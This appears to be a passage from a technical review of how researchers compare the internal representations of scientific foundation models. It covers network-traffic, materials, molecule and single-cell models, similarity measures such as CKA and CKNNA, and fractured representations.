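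Some groups of features played similar roles in several simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond to the standard ways physicists break down a flow. The researchers linked some of Walrus's systematic errors, such as spreading energy too widely or concentrating it too much, to changes in which features were active. They warn that the patchiness may come partly from the autoencoder or from looking at a single layer. Similarly, few features in PolarBERT, the neutrino model, matched a tested concept.

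Networking experts have spent decades choosing measurements that describe a flow of traffic, such as its duration and packet sizes. In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) compared these measurements with the frozen representations of four models. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two descriptions of the same inputs agree perfectly on which inputs are similar. The average CKA ranged from 0.03 for ET-BERT, whose input is only packet contents, to 0.14 for netFound, whose input also includes packet headers. All four models scored lower on traffic from real networks than from controlled environments.

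The models may still encode these measurements, because a low CKA, like a low reverse R², shows only that the measurements account for little of the representation. If one of 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance were exactly the flow's duration, a linear probe would recover it perfectly, but linear CKA would be only 1/√100 = 0.1.

The researchers used probes to look for conditions that no packet records directly. In emulated traffic, a linear probe on netFound detected a change in how routers manage their queues (F1 of 0.93) much better than a change in how senders respond to congestion (F1 of 0.60). The other three models did worse on both. Each set of emulated traffic had only about 100 flows.

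Replacing the packets' contents with random tokens drastically changed the representations of every model except netFound. YaTC's new representations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the old ones. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to reuse these models, because they depend on contents that are often encrypted in real networks or left out of the recorded data.

### Agreement between models as a criterion

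All of these studies compare a model with concepts people already have. One could instead compare models with each other. If networks with different designs and training data represent matter in the same way, that shared structure may reflect something real about matter.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their main measure, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), depends on which structures each model represents as similar. Let *K<sub>ij</sub>* be the similarity of one model's vectors for structures *i* and *j*, minus the average similarity, and let *L<sub>ij</sub>* be the same for another model. Let *α<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if *j* is among the 25 nearest neighbours of *i* in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

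Align(*K*, *L*) = Σ *α<sub>ij</sub>* *K<sub>ij</sub>* *L<sub>ij</sub>*

CKNNA = Align(*K*, *L*) / √(Align(*K*, *K*) × Align(*L*, *L*)).

If all neighbours were equally similar, CKNNA would be the share of neighbours the models have in common. Two models that shared 10 of each structure's 25 neighbours would then score 0.4.

Models that receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms had internal representations that aligned strongly with one another. These representations also aligned to some extent with those of models that receive molecules only as text. Protein models given sequences aligned even more closely with those given structures. Among materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model.

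Edamadaka and colleagues propose that a model counts as foundational only if it performs well and its representations align with those of other models that perform well. An accurate model that is unlike the others may have learned a solution that works only on a narrow range of inputs. Their example is MACE-OFF, which predicts the energies of small molecules well but aligns weakly with the other strong models. On a broader set of molecules, a version of ORB-v3 did substantially better than MACE-OFF, as they would expect.

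MACE-OFF, however, was trained on small organic molecules, while most of the models it differs from were trained on inorganic materials. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar kinds of structure, training data shape a representation more than architecture does. MACE-OFF may differ only because it is a specialist, in which case the criterion would count against a model for being trained on data suited to its specialty.

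Performance has to be part of the criterion because models can also have similar representations when all their predictions are wrong. Most of the materials models were not trained on anything like the large, distorted molecules in the OMol25 dataset. Nearly all of them predicted the molecules' energies badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. On these molecules, models with the same architecture resembled each other most, whatever their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse onto representations that lack the features needed to describe such molecules, and conclude that materials models are not yet foundational.

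They measured this second kind of agreement with information imbalance. This measure takes each structure's nearest neighbour in one model, finds that neighbour's rank in the other model, and multiplies the average rank by 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of structures. The result is close to 0 if one model's neighbours predict the other's and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The models agreed more on OMol25 than on familiar materials by this measure, but less by CKNNA. The two results are compatible because, with 50,000 structures, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of only 0.02, although a neighbour ranked 500th is far outside the 25 that CKNNA considers.

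### Other reasons for models to agree

Some of the measured similarity between models is due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examines an influential claim that vision and language models converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. It shows that the expected CKA score for two unrelated representations grows with *d*/*n*, the number of activations divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match raises the score further, especially for deep models.

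To correct for this, they shuffle which input in one model goes with which in the other, and recalculate the similarity many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

*s*<sub>cal</sub> = max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 into 0.20. It lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and the CKA between vision and language models from 0.86 to 0.45. For CKNNA, the correlation stayed near 0.87. More capable language models therefore do match vision models more closely in which inputs are neighbours, if not in the distances between them.

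This is reassuring for most of Edamadaka and colleagues' results, which use CKNNA, 50,000 structures and one layer per model. But their evidence about MACE-OFF comes from 1,000 molecules and a measure based on the distances between all of them, and width can inflate measures of that kind.

Shuffling does not remove agreement that comes from shared architecture or shared data. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones were, so a comparison of models needs a random-initialisation baseline, just as a probe does. Shared data could explain part of the convergence towards UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues measured this convergence on structures from OMat24, a dataset that UMA Medium and many of the other models had trained on. Training on OMat24 should make models more accurate on those structures and more similar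 to UMA Medium, even if none of them has learned anything universal. Shared data can't be the whole explanation, because larger models came closer to UMA Medium than smaller ones of the same family.

Models that share training data can also share errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) examined three widely used potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three predicted energies and forces that were too low for surfaces, defects and other arrangements of atoms far from equilibrium, which were underrepresented in their training data. Fine-tuning on a single additional example corrected much of the error, and *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports a smaller error in models trained on more varied structures.

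The biological labels given to features can themselves create agreement. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found that in both Geneformer and scGPT, about 53% of the pairs of features that influence each other share a biological label. The study attributes this to how the databases are organised, with broad categories that contain many narrower ones.

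### The same picture from two different networks

A different problem is that two networks can behave identically but be organised very differently inside, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour there. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and each neuron's activations can be displayed as a picture too.

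One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent, the usual method, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. One weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, with symmetry only in the output, and changing a weight distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated ideas together. They expect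 such a network to be harder to adapt to anything new.

The evidence comes from three pictures, and changing weights one at a time is not the same as learning a new task. The researchers chose which weight changes to illustrate, though they published all of them. They don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect.

If large models are fractured in this way, the criterion of Edamadaka and colleagues could miss it. Good performance would not rule it out, as the skull shows. Agreement with other strong models would not rule it out either, because those models learned by similar methods and may be fractured too. Kumar and colleagues see a hint of the problem in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It answered correctly in all three trials when asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but wrongly in all three when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Newer models make fewer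 such mistakes, but they might have learned the right answers for more kinds of object without learning one method of addition that works for all of them.
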